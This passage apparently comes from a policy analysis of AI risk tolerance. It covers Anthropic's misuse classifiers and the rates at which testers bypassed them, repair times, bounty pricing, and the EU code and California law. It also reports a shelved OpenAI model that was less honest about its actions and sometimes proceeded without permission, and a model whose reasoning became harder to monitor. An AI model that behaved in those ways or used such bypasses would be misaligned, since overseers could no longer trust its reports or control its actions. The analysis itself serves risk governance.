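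The classifiers that protected Opus 4 were smaller than those in the challenge, and Anthropic wanted them to block fewer harmless questions. Either change could have weakened them, and Anthropic warned that the released system might be easier to beat. It compared the two generations with automated tests. On a set of successful attacks collected from outside testers, the system that had withstood thousands of hours of human effort scored 93.1%, and the version intended for release scored 98.3%. This is good evidence that the new classifiers were at least as strong against known attacks, but the tests didn't measure how they would do against new ones.

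Other automated tests gave very different figures. The new classifiers blocked 99.7% of 10,000 variations on 25 harmful biology questions, and everything in a set from an internal trial about planning an attack. They blocked only 64.6% and 72.3% of two public sets of biology questions. Anthropic had not expected them to block everything in the public sets, because the sets' designers had left out the most dangerous material. That explanation is reasonable, but it means someone must judge which questions resemble a real attacker's. Of 1,000 real attempts, about 17 would get through if they resembled the attacks collected from testers, and about 3 if they resembled the variations on the 25 questions, though such variations are weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated questions.

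Anthropic also measured how quickly it could repair a weakness. It trained a new classifier on variations of attacks from the first half of an earlier testing period, and the success rate of attacks from the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took an hour or two, but deploying it could take days. More basic flaws might take weeks or months to fix.

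Testers found a few ways past the newer safeguards, but Anthropic had effective fixes for all of them. In a trial with eight people in each group, novices using one of these bypasses planned no better than novices with only the internet, though a trial this small could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

### From expert hours to a probability of harm

Fifty hours is little more than a week of full-time work, and Anthropic expected a weapons project to take weeks or months. The effort needed to beat the classifiers would therefore not stop a skilled and determined attacker. It might still prevent most harm if such attackers are rare, but testing the classifiers does not measure how many such attackers there are.

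An analyst needs several other numbers to convert the hours it takes to find a bypass into a probability of harm. Suppose a bypass takes 50 hours to find, 100 people a year want a model's help with a weapon, a tenth of them have the skill and patience to find the bypass, and each person who gets help has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Ten people get help, so the yearly risk is about 1%. With the same 50-hour bypass, the risk is nearly 10% if one of the ten publishes it and all 100 use it equally well, and close to zero if Anthropic repairs the weakness before any of them learns much.

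The average is also hard to interpret. It covers only the four people who succeeded, and the testers who gave up might have needed much longer. A grader told testers how good their answers were, whereas a real attacker would often have to guess. But a real attacker might be more persistent than someone in a public challenge. Anthropic also noted that some questions are easier to get answered than others, and that attackers will learn from experience. Nobody knows how far these errors cancel out.

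Finding no bypass in 3,000 hours of testing only rules out discovery rates above about one per 1,000 hours, at 95% confidence. Ten people working full time would put in 1,000 hours in less than three weeks.

Expert hours are more useful for comparing safeguards tested under the same conditions, since a system that takes 50 hours to beat is clearly stronger than one that takes five minutes. Anthropic also used expert hours to judge its bounty, which paid $1,500 to $26,000 for each universal bypass. The top payment comes to $520 an hour for 50 hours' work. Someone who wanted a weapon might pay more, so Anthropic planned to look for evidence that bypasses were worth more elsewhere.

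### Anthropic's argument that the whole was enough

Anthropic based its conclusion on all of these measures together. It considered the most serious threat to be a publicly known universal bypass that largely preserved the quality of the model's answers. It argued that such bypasses would be hard to find and that it would probably notice and fix them quickly, so it estimated that one would generally be available "1 day out of 5–10, or less".

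This estimate is the closest thing in the safeguards report to a number for the accepted risk, and it is fairly high. One day in ten is about 36 days a year, and one day in five is 73. The share of time when users can find a working bypass is roughly the time Anthropic takes to notice and repair each one, divided by the average time between discoveries. If someone publishes a new bypass every 20 days and Anthropic takes two days to notice and repair it, the share is one in ten. If Anthropic takes ten days, the upper end of its range for ordinary repairs, the share is one in two.

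How the days are spread out also matters. If the 36 days were scattered, the gaps would repeatedly interrupt a project that needed steady help, but 36 days in a row might be enough to finish a good part of it. Anthropic's tolerance for occasional bypasses thus depends on its assumption that attackers need help for weeks or months. The company considered this assumption highly likely to capture most of the risk, but said it could not be confident about how much a novice might gain in a short time.

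Anthropic listed six other routes to harm, including theft of the model and abuse of a trusted customer's exemption from the classifiers, and considered each unlikely. If each route had an independent 5% chance of being open to a particular attacker, there would be a 26% chance that at least one was open. Anthropic did not give percentages, so readers can't calculate the actual combined chance.

Anthropic's policy also required it to specify in advance what evidence would show that the system was within "the accepted risk range". In the public report, Anthropic listed several things it would monitor, such as leaked credentials and public bypasses, but set no limits for them. It said it would "consider costly remediations" if bypasses were available far more often than it expected. An outsider who found that a bypass was available every third day could therefore show that Anthropic's forecast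 was wrong, but would struggle to show that Anthropic had broken its standard.

### OpenAI's wording

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI releases a model with "High" capability. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. This standard is more demanding than Anthropic's in one respect, because OpenAI has to use its test results to estimate the risk of harm, while Anthropic could meet its standard by showing that its safeguards were hard to beat. But OpenAI defines only the severity of the harm and does not specify an acceptable probability with "sufficiently", just as Anthropic did not with "robust".

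For a model with "Critical" capability, OpenAI also requires sufficient safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, announced that Astra was the first model to reach this level in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI required stronger safeguards for Astra, but it would have to do so just to keep the residual risk constant. If a successful attempt to misuse a new model is ten times as likely to cause a catastrophe, safeguards that stopped 99% of attempts must stop 99.9%.

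OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes several layers of protection, including alignment training, blocking and monitoring. Two layers that each stop 90% of attempts will together let through 10 of every 1,000 if they fail independently, but 50 if half of the attempts that beat one layer also beat the other. To show that the layers are sufficient, a company therefore needs evidence about how they fail together. In other industries, a company would present such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls a safety case an "aspirational north star" and says it is hard to make one as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

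Other companies use similarly vague standards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' safety policies against 65 criteria, most adapted from practice in older high-risk industries. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Stelling and colleagues argue that such companies set their tolerance implicitly when they choose their safeguards. The scores involve judgement and cover only written policies, so a company's practice might be better or worse than its score suggests.

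They recommend that companies pair each capability threshold with a measurable level of protection, and use a risk model to show why that level keeps the remaining risk within what they tolerate. In the opening example, a company that tolerated a yearly risk of 0.1% would have to show that its safeguards stopped 99.9% of attempts. It would still have to defend the assumptions that there are 1,000 attempts and that one success in 1,000 leads to catastrophe, but critics could dispute each assumption separately.

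### The cost of blocking legitimate users

A company can nearly always stop more misuse by blocking more questions, but it will also turn away more biologists, doctors and students. Suppose that in one year people ask a model 10 million harmless questions about biology, and 1,000 people try to misuse it. A lenient filter stops 99% of the misuse and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the harmless questions, or 10,000. A strict filter stops 99.9% of the misuse and wrongly blocks 1%, or 100,000. The strict filter stops nine more attempts but blocks 90,000 more harmless questions.

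If each successful attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, those refusals reduce the yearly risk by almost one percentage point, and most people would probably accept them. If the chance is one in 10 million, they reduce the risk by less than one in a million, and they are harder to justify when some of the blocked questions come from people developing vaccines. The best setting for the filter depends on this probability, which nobody can measure well, and on how much society values research relative to safety.

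Anthropic reports that it encountered this trade-off in its own tests, where the quick repair that cut successful attacks from 11% to 0.53% also increased wrongful blocking on one set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. It thought training the classifiers on more harmless biology could reduce these errors. Anthropic also lets customers with a legitimate need apply for an exemption, so a strict filter blocks less legitimate work, but this requires careful vetting.

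Blocking too much can also make a model less safe. Anthropic expected few people to look for bypasses partly because its classifiers affected only a narrow range of uses. If the classifiers also blocked students' questions about ordinary chemistry, many more people would have a reason to look for bypasses, and some would publish them. A regulator who set only a minimum rate for blocking misuse might therefore encourage companies to block so broadly that bypasses became more common. A rule that also limited how many harmless questions the safeguards may block would be safer, though companies may not be able to meet both requirements with current methods.

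### Two decisions not to release

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, according to a Reuters story published by CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two areas. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that the model was less honest about the actions it had taken, and that it sometimes continued a task without asking permission or used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

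These faults are in the model's own behaviour, so filters against misuse would have done little to correct them. OpenAI still had to decide how much of this behaviour to accept. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The phrase suggests a near miss, but outsiders can't tell from it where the bar was. If OpenAI applied the same bar to both models, it lies somewhere between the predecessor's behaviour, which OpenAI accepted, and this model's, which it rejected. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra also meant giving up its improvement over earlier models at completing difficult tasks without help.

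Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models because of concerns about misuse. Amodei wrote in his November essay that the company's misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). This pause was separate from the delay of at least six weeks in the initial training of Anthropic's next model, which Lotz (2026) also described in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic's standard had no numerical threshold, but it still led the company to push back some launches.

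Several explanations are compatible with Anthropic's reason for the pause. Attackers may have become better at beating the classifiers. The new models may be more dangerous, so the same block rate would leave a higher risk. Anthropic may also have become less willing to accept a risk it would have accepted for Opus 4. Only the last would be a change in its risk tolerance. Amodei wrote that developers can make the risks "very small" with the right choices, though never zero. If Anthropic published its classifiers' scores on a fixed set of attacks before and after the pause, outsiders could see how much the classifiers had improved. To judge whether the improvement was enough, they would also need to know what level of risk counts as "very small".

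## What EU and US rules leave to developers and technical bodies

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to release a model only if its risks are "acceptable", and each company defines that word for itself. California makes large developers publish their plans for avoiding disasters that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, but sets no limit on how likely such a disaster may be. Neither the EU code nor California's law contains a full risk tolerance, which would need both a probability and a severity.

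### Acceptance criteria in the European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning harms serious enough to affect public health, safety or society as a whole. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the European Commission describes as a voluntary tool for showing compliance with the Act, covers these risks in its Safety and Security chapter. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of that chapter.

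A company that signs must consider at least four risks: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each one it must define measurable "systemic risk tiers" based on what the model can do, in other words capability thresholds. These must include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The company may add estimates of risk to the tiers, but does not have to.

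The company must then justify why using these tiers keeps the risk acceptable. The code's glossary does not clarify what "acceptable" means, because it defines acceptance criteria as the criteria that companies use to decide whether risks are acceptable. Suppose two companies each have a model that can complete 28 of the 32 steps needed to take over AISI's simulated corporate network. If one sets its tier at 20 steps and the other at all 32, only the first must add safeguards. Both tiers are measurable, and each company could reasonably defend its choice.

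Companies must also estimate the probability and severity of each harm, but they may use words instead of numbers. The code gives "moderate" as an example of a risk score and "unlikely" as an example of a probability. Readers can interpret such words very differently, as with the ratings in Anthropic's Risk Reports.

The code does make it harder for a company to relax its criteria quietly. The company must settle its framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market, give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days, and log how and why it changes the framework later. A company could still choose its first tiers after seeing early test results, since most testing may already be finished two weeks before launch.

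One provision of the code comes close to setting an acceptable level of risk. A company may skip outside evaluation of a model that is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model". Any model already on the market when the chapter appeared in July 2025 can serve as the reference if the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. In effect, the code treats the risks of mid-2025 models as acceptable by default. The exemption matters less for the leading models of late 2026, which are far more capable.

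### An "appropriate" margin and state-of-the-art elicitation

When a company compares a model with its tiers, it must include a safety margin "appropriate for the systemic risk". The margin has to allow for improvements in the model after testing, abilities that testing failed to reveal, and safeguards that people bypass. The code does not specify how large the margin must be. The glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing the risk. A company could argue that a sixfold buffer in effective compute, a twofold buffer or a written explanation is suitable for its purpose.

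The duty on elicitation is more demanding. Companies must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to avoid missing a model's abilities and to stop the model from hiding them. They must also match the elicitation that "misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario" could achieve, which would rule out very small token budgets even if the only attackers were ordinary criminals. But each company writes its own scenarios, so it chooses which attackers it has to match.

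The drafters were more exact about who might steal a model. They defined one kind of threat as equivalent to ten experienced professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on an operation. The full €1 million would pay for roughly 100,000 of AISI's long hacking runs, at about $10 each. Applying the same definition to elicitation would have set a minimum level of effort without naming a token budget, and that minimum would have risen automatically as tokens became cheaper.

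The code also does not set a confidence level. A company can use "large enough sample sizes" and measures of statistical power to help show that its tests are rigorous. One company could therefore choose 80% confidence and run about half as many trials as another that chose 95%. Most of the numbers in the chapter concern procedure. For most risks, evaluators should have at least 20 business days to prepare, run and analyse a test, and the company must send the AI Office at least five random samples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Safeguards must be "sufficiently robust", but like Anthropic's "robust" and OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize", the phrase does not specify how much is enough.

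### What reaches the AI Office

The Commission has been able to enforce these parts of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. Through the AI Office, it can demand documents from a company, run its own evaluations of a model and request corrective measures. Companies that follow the code must send the Office a report before they release a model. The report must include a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable, the conditions under which that argument would fail, the size of the safety margins, and how evaluators elicited and scored the model's performance. With this material, the Office could work out what a different margin or scoring rule would have implied.

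Martino Lena doubts that the Office will recognise the choices it needs to examine. In her view, companies make judgements about what "safe" means and when to stop testing, but the regulator receives them as technical findings. The code requires companies to justify some of these judgements, such as their risk tiers, but does not define an adequate justification. Many others are not recorded as decisions.

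OpenAI's practice of counting refusals as successes is one of her examples. Another comes from the same safety report on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI found that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. It released Astra anyway, treated the model's alignment as the main safeguard and said it would not accept further deterioration in monitoring. With better measurements, OpenAI could learn how much its monitoring had deteriorated, but it would still have to decide how much deterioration to accept.

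Martino Lena's last example is a pair of decisions by Anthropic. The company did not give AISI access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before releasing it, yet a few days later it committed to hosting outside evaluators. She accepts that both decisions may have been made in good faith, but worries that a company's good faith and commercial interests then determine what regulators should decide.

The diagnosis is weaker for the first example than for the second and third, because a company that follows the code has to report how it scored its tests. The Office would learn of the rule on refusals and could ask for the result under another rule. But Martino Lena estimates that a model's safety depends on dozens of such choices, and officials reading a long technical report have to notice which ones matter. She proposes a public taxonomy of the points where these choices arise.

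### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, is more specific about severity. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, it defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model giving expert-level help with a weapon.

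An earlier Assembly analysis set the threshold at more than 100 people harmed, so legislators considered how severe a disaster had to be. They gave no number for its probability, requiring only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". If incidents harming more than 50 people are twice as likely as those harming more than 100, lowering the threshold from 100 to 50 doubles the probability of an incident that the definition covers. If one company considers a yearly chance of 1 in 100 material and another considers 1 in 1,000 material, their probability thresholds differ by a factor of ten.

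Different wording could have excluded most of these risks. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* contrasts the California law with New York's RAISE Act, which, as then proposed, covered harm only if it was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a massacre is foreseeable and arguably material, but few people would call the massacre probable.

The law also requires the harm to come from a single incident. If a model helped with 100 separate attacks that each killed 20 people, the 2,000 deaths would not meet the definition, because no single attack killed or injured enough people. A model that helps criminals carry out many small attacks could therefore pose no catastrophic risk under the law, even if the total harm exceeds the threshold.

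California's AI safety law leaves capability thresholds and safeguards to the developers. According to the bill's official digest on CalMatters, each large developer must write, follow and publish a framework describing its approach, and send the state summaries of certain risk assessments. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that these requirements apply to about five to eight companies, and notes that violations carry penalties. The penalties may give companies a reason to make less specific promises, because a violation is easier to show when a company has promised to stop 99% of misuse than when it has promised "robust" protection.

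*Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, defends California's law as a way to gather evidence. Because companies have much of the expertise, the law leaves them to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies check their claims. The report identifies several decisions California still has to make in implementing the law, including how detailed the companies' frameworks should be. The level of detail could affect the accepted risk more than it appears to, because officials can verify a claim only if it is precise enough to be proved wrong. For example, if a framework states a block rate and the test behind it, an official can repeat the test.

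Singer and colleagues want California to go beyond SB 53 by building up its capacity to evaluate models and preparing for AI that fully automates AI research. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, so California's decisions about the details may spread.

### Minimum standards under the White House accord

The accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 contains less about the level of risk than either of these texts. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the companies agreed to adopt controls that "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of their models, and to give staff enough power to keep models from hacking into other systems. The signatories announced no means of enforcement, and Trump called the agreement "morally binding".

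The companies have agreed to hire external auditors and announce plans for their technical controls by the end of December 2026. The "minimum internal standards" for those controls are due a month later, so the auditors could start before the standards exist. As Stan notes, the auditors also have no deadline for finishing.

These minimum standards are internal to each company, so there could be six different ones. One company might require its monitoring to catch 90% of a model's attempts to enter systems without permission, and another might require 99%. An auditor could truthfully report that both companies meet their standards, even if the first misses ten times as many attempts.

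It is not yet clear who will decide how strict the standards must be. The companies may decide separately, or together through a self-regulatory organisation. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Jay Clayton, head of the government's AI task force, may let industry leaders set up such an organisation for safety and security standards.

The US government may also be applying a standard of its own. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says a Senate bill requiring approval before each release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If so, officials already judge which models are safe enough. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026), the administration withheld its rules for frontier models after meeting the leading companies in August. Outsiders therefore can't easily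 tell how strict the standard is, and they can't compare it with what voters would accept.

In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the Senate to let the government, "not AI companies", set mandatory standards. Their letter does not specify how much risk those standards should allow. If Congress did only what the groups asked, officials rather than companies would choose the level of risk, and Congress might never vote on that level.

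### A burden of proof as a risk tolerance

A law can also set the level of accepted risk through its burden of proof. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that, under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered this weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic promised to rewrite a different part of the bill, the one that would override some state laws.

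How much risk this rule allows depends on how a court reads it. Suppose a judge blocked a model only when a catastrophe was more likely than not. That threshold would be right at a loss ratio of 1, where an unsafe release is no worse than a needless delay. A regulator with a loss ratio of 100 would block every model with more than about a 1% chance of being unsafe, including those between 1% and 50% that the judge would allow. A judge who counted a 5% chance of catastrophe as a "risk" would come much closer to the regulator's threshold.

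The word "imminent" excludes more cases. A court might agree that a model could help a novice make a weapon over weeks or months, as Anthropic assumed for Claude Opus 4, but still not find the danger imminent on the day of release.

Anthropic applied the opposite burden of proof to itself in May 2025, when it gave Opus 4 stricter protections as a precaution. A government lawyer with the same evidence could not have proved that the model was dangerous, let alone that disaster was near. One argument for this difference is that a company that is too cautious with its own model can change its mind the next day, while a government that could block products on weak evidence might do so for political reasons. A demanding standard of proof protects against that, but it also means accepting more risk when the evidence is unclear, as it usually is for frontier models.

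Other bills in Congress would divide the burden differently. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft from Senate negotiators that combines a duty of care for AI companies with a power to stop unsafe releases. Under the MONITOR Act, the licensing bill that Hashim and colleagues describe, a model would need approval before release, so unresolved doubt could keep it off the market. Under the SAFE AI Act, models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

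If a trial's results neither proved nor ruled out that a model doubled people's scores, as in the hypothetical uplift trial, a licensing agency could refuse approval, but under Anthropic's draft the government would lose. By choosing one law over the other, the legislature would change the accepted risk considerably, even though neither law states a probability.

### Hazard levels set by agencies

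*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a proposal from November 2026, would have federal agencies, rather than companies, define what counts as dangerous. Agencies responsible for technical standards, energy, defence, intelligence and health would agree on a scale of AI hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires. The proposal bases this system on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle germs. The agencies would test the scale against real incidents and publish it within six months. Federal examiners inside the companies would check that each model's safeguards matched its risk.

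A common scale would remove some of the freedom the European code allows. The two companies with equally capable models could no longer set their tiers at 20 and 32 steps, because the agencies would choose one number for both. Critics could also attack a published scale directly, as they attacked EPA's new assumptions about formaldehyde.

The proposal does not settle how much risk may remain at each level. Its principle is that riskier models need stronger protection, but the added protection could be too small to offset the added risk. For example, suppose successful misuse is ten times as likely to cause a catastrophe at level 3 as at level 2. Raising the required block rate from 99% to 99.5% would halve the share of attempts that succeed, but the residual risk would still be five times as high. The proposal would leave the agencies to decide whether residual risk may rise from one level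 to the next, which is a political question.

The agencies could use real incidents to check parts of the scale, such as whether it would have flagged a model that later broke into another company's systems. They could not check the top level this way, because there has been no AI-assisted biological catastrophe. Someone would also have to decide how thoroughly to test models, since an examiner with a small token budget could place a model at too low a level.

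### The case for flexible wording

AI changes faster than law, which gives legislators a good reason to avoid precise numbers. Singer and colleagues call this problem an evidence dilemma, because acting too early can entrench rules that don't work, while waiting leaves society exposed. Martino Lena wants companies to reveal far more about their choices but thinks asking regulators for fixed safety standards is too optimistic.

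Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would grow about 14-fold in that time. A test designed when Congress passed the bill could be far too easy by the time companies had to take it.

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, a threshold that may become outdated. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then after two years a developer could match the ability of a model just above this threshold with about a ninth of the computing power, and the law would not cover the new model.

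Numbers can also be wrong from the start. The US nuclear commissioners proposed a limit on large radioactive releases that turned out to be far too strict for its purpose. They could drop it because it was only a guideline. If Congress had put it in a statute, correcting it would have taken another act of Congress.

Flexible wording can make a rule stricter over time. AISI's findings on token budgets changed what counts as state-of-the-art elicitation, so companies that follow the European code should now test with larger budgets than they would have used in 2025, although nobody has amended the code. The code also provides for the AI Office to issue guidance on how to interpret it. But part of the standard depends on the industry itself, since the glossary defines best practice as what developers of these models accept as best. The code reduces this problem by defining the state of the art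 as going beyond best practice.

These arguments apply better to methods than to the risk tolerance. A token budget can be out of date within a year, but a rule that no release may add more than one percentage point to the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack would mean much the same in 2030 as in 2026, apart from inflation. A better reason to leave such a limit out of the law is that nobody can yet estimate the probability reliably, so a company could meet the limit by adjusting its threat model.

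## How the choices combine, and where the cases differ

Adjusting threat models, test budgets, confidence levels, margins or safeguard standards can satisfy a limit without making anyone safer, and the effects of these adjustments may multiply.

### Two teams with the same goal

Suppose a legislature bans any model release that would significantly raise the chance of a cyberattack causing more than $1 billion in damage. Two teams of experts apply this rule to the same model, and each makes four choices it could defend in public.

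| Choice | Lenient team | Strict team | Ratio | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test budget | 2 million tokens, which finds a 5% success rate | 50 million tokens, which finds 30% | 6 | 6 |
| Confidence level | 80% | 95% | 1.86 | 11.2 |
| Safety margin | None | Threefold | 3 | 33.5 |
| Share of misuse that safeguards must stop | 99% | 99.9% | 10 | 335 |

The lenient team could release a model about 335 times as risky as any the strict team would release. If the strict team's choices left a yearly chance of disaster of 1 in 100,000, the lenient team's would leave about 1 in 300. The two British nuclear limits differ by a factor of only 100. So if a parliament tightened its limit 100-fold but the lenient team replaced the strict one, the accepted risk would still more than triple.

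These ratios are illustrative. AISI offered the 5% and 30% success rates as an example of what a larger budget might reveal, and the other pairs are plausible options. The ratios can be multiplied only if the choices have independent effects.

In practice the choices may overlap. As Ziosi and colleagues point out, the European code's safety margin has to allow for abilities that testing missed. A team that has already tested with 50 million tokens needs that margin less, and if the strict team drops it, the gap between the teams falls from 335 to about 112. The difference in success rates also matters less if attackers can keep trying. In 20 independent attempts, an attacker would succeed at least once 64% of the time at the lower rate and nearly always at the higher one. The sixfold ratio between the rates then shrinks to about 1.6, and the gap between the teams falls further, to 29.

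The tenfold difference in safeguards depends on the legislature's choice of the word "significantly". If the rule set a numerical limit and required each team to show that the residual risk was below it, the teams would have to work out how strong the safeguards must be. They could still differ by a factor of 33 because of their other three choices, and by more if they disagreed about how many people would try to misuse the model.

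A team may also be lenient on one choice and strict on another. If two teams made all four choices by coin toss, one would be lenient on all four and the other strict on all four in only one pair of teams in 128, and about half of pairs would differ by a factor of five or less. A difference by a factor in the hundreds is likely only if something pushes a team's choices all toward leniency or all toward strictness.

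### How far real experts have disagreed

Chemical regulators have faced the problem of overlapping factors before. To set a limit, assessors may divide a dose by up to five tenfold factors, which allow for problems such as short studies or missing data. Applying all five would set the limit at 1/100,000 of the dose. In 2002 an EPA technical panel called this inappropriate because the factors overlap, and recommended a maximum combined factor of 3,000. It added that if uncertainty is at its greatest in all five areas, the data probably cannot support any limit.

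Real experts have disagreed by more than the two invented teams did. Manufacturers use bisphenol A in plastics and the linings of food cans. In 2023 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) set the tolerable daily intake at 0.2 nanograms per kilogram of body weight, a 20,000th of its temporary limit from 2015. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment set it at 200 nanograms, 1,000 times EFSA's new figure. bibra, a toxicology consultancy, cites research suggesting that threefold differences between companies' limits are normal and tenfold ones may be justified.

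EFSA based its limit on an increase in certain immune cells in mice. BfR doubted that this change would harm people and used reduced sperm counts in rats instead. It also objected that EFSA had converted mouse doses to human doses using blood measurements from too few animals over a single hour. BfR thought this conversion alone made EFSA's limit 10 to 100 times too low. According to the Committee on Toxicity's *Supplementary statement to the COT's position paper on bisphenol A (BPA)* (2026), EFSA accounted for uncertainty by multiplying fixed factors, while BfR used probability distributions and aimed to protect 99% of people with 95% confidence.

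EFSA estimated that people's intake was 100 to 1,000 times its new limit, which put intake at or below the limit set by Germany's BfR. The EU adopted a ban on bisphenol A in materials that touch food in December 2024. The case for a ban would have been much weaker if officials had relied on BfR's limit.

Scientific error may explain some of the thousandfold gap. If BfR is right about the conversion, better measurements would show it. The British committee that advises on chemicals in food also concluded that the evidence did not support a limit as low as EFSA's. But better measurements would not determine whether to count a change in immune cells as harm before anyone knows that it causes disease.

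### The cases side by side

The table compares the cases by who made the instrument choices and how those choices affected the accepted risk. Diabetes drugs have their own row because the FDA, unlike most AI companies, published both a limit and a confidence level.

| Case | Who chose | Numerical goal? | Public? | Effect on accepted risk | Can outsiders measure the effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
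| US chemical defaults | EPA, with one factor from Congress | Rarely | Yes | Often stricter, but laxer for formaldehyde and for harms left out | Partly, because the true effect of low doses is unknown |
| US nuclear safety goals | NRC commissioners and staff | Yes, 0.1% of existing risks | Yes | Stricter for releases, laxer for omitted hazards | Largely, for hazards in the model |
| Heart risk from diabetes drugs | FDA | Yes, until 2020 | Yes | Stricter than before 2008 | Yes, by formula |
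| Test budgets for hacking | Evaluators | No | AISI publishes its limits, but others may not | Laxer with small budgets, stricter with undefended targets | Yes, by repeating the test |
| Confidence in clean AI tests | Companies and evaluators | Rarely | Rarely | Laxer when tests are small | Yes, by formula, if trials are independent |
| Anthropic's margins and burden of proof | Anthropic | A sixfold buffer until 2024, but no risk limit | Mostly | Stricter for Claude Opus 4, laxer in version 3 | Barely |
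| Safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI | The companies | No | Partly | Unclear without a stated limit | Only by comparing safeguards |
| EU code and California law | Mostly the companies | California sets only a severity | Partly | Depends on the company | Rarely |

### How well the effects can be measured

Evaluators can calculate the effect of a confidence level or a sample size before they run a test. By Kaur's figures, a model that fails once in 1,000 attempts has a 59% chance of completing 520 prompts without a failure, but only a 0.7% chance of completing 5,000. A legislature could use a table of such figures to decide how much testing to pay for.

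Evaluators can find out what a larger token budget will reveal only by trying it. AISI found that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%, while on medical questions every model levelled off within its usual budget. A correction worked out for one field may therefore be wrong for another. But a regulator with access to the model can repeat a test with a larger budget, so a company cannot easily hide the effect of a small one.

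The effect of safeguards and margins depends on quantities that nobody knows well, such as how many people want to cause a catastrophe and how much help they need. Experts can give a range for the remaining risk, but a range that reflects their full uncertainty may be wide enough to include both a strict and a lenient standard.

Other choices determine which harms count, and a larger sample or a wider confidence interval will not reveal a harm that has been left out. Kaur notes that a stricter grader, which flags borderline answers as harmful, raises the measured failure rate even though the model has not changed. Ziosi and colleagues argue that capability thresholds are poorly suited to some risks, including those to fundamental rights, because a model's performance does not reveal them. The American nuclear goals largely left out contaminated land. Under California's law, many small attacks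 do not count as one disaster.

Companies can also overlook harms when they judge each risk separately. Suppose a company accepts a 1% yearly chance of disaster from each of the four risks that the European code requires it to consider. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is nearly 4% a year. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies' safety frameworks often have no criteria for judging this combined risk.

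### Leakage towards strictness

Experts often make a rule stricter than its stated goal requires. *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments* describes this in the federal programme for cleaning up polluted sites. EPA set criteria for acceptable risk, then issued assessment guidelines that lead to much more protective clean-ups than those criteria call for. A National Academies report defines conservatism as deliberately choosing an estimate more likely to overstate a risk than to understate it. An assessor can do this at every step without deciding how much the final estimate should overstate the risk, as with Nichols and Zeckhauser's five doubled factors.

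A stricter limit can also push people towards a worse substitute, as Nichols and Zeckhauser warned. Before the EU banned bisphenol A, a Dutch government institute had listed possible substitutes but acknowledged that most lacked adequate toxicity data. The ban also covers some related chemicals as a precaution, which reduces the danger of switching to a worse one. A rule that kept a well-tested AI model off the market could similarly send users to a rival with weaker safeguards.

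### Who pays for delay

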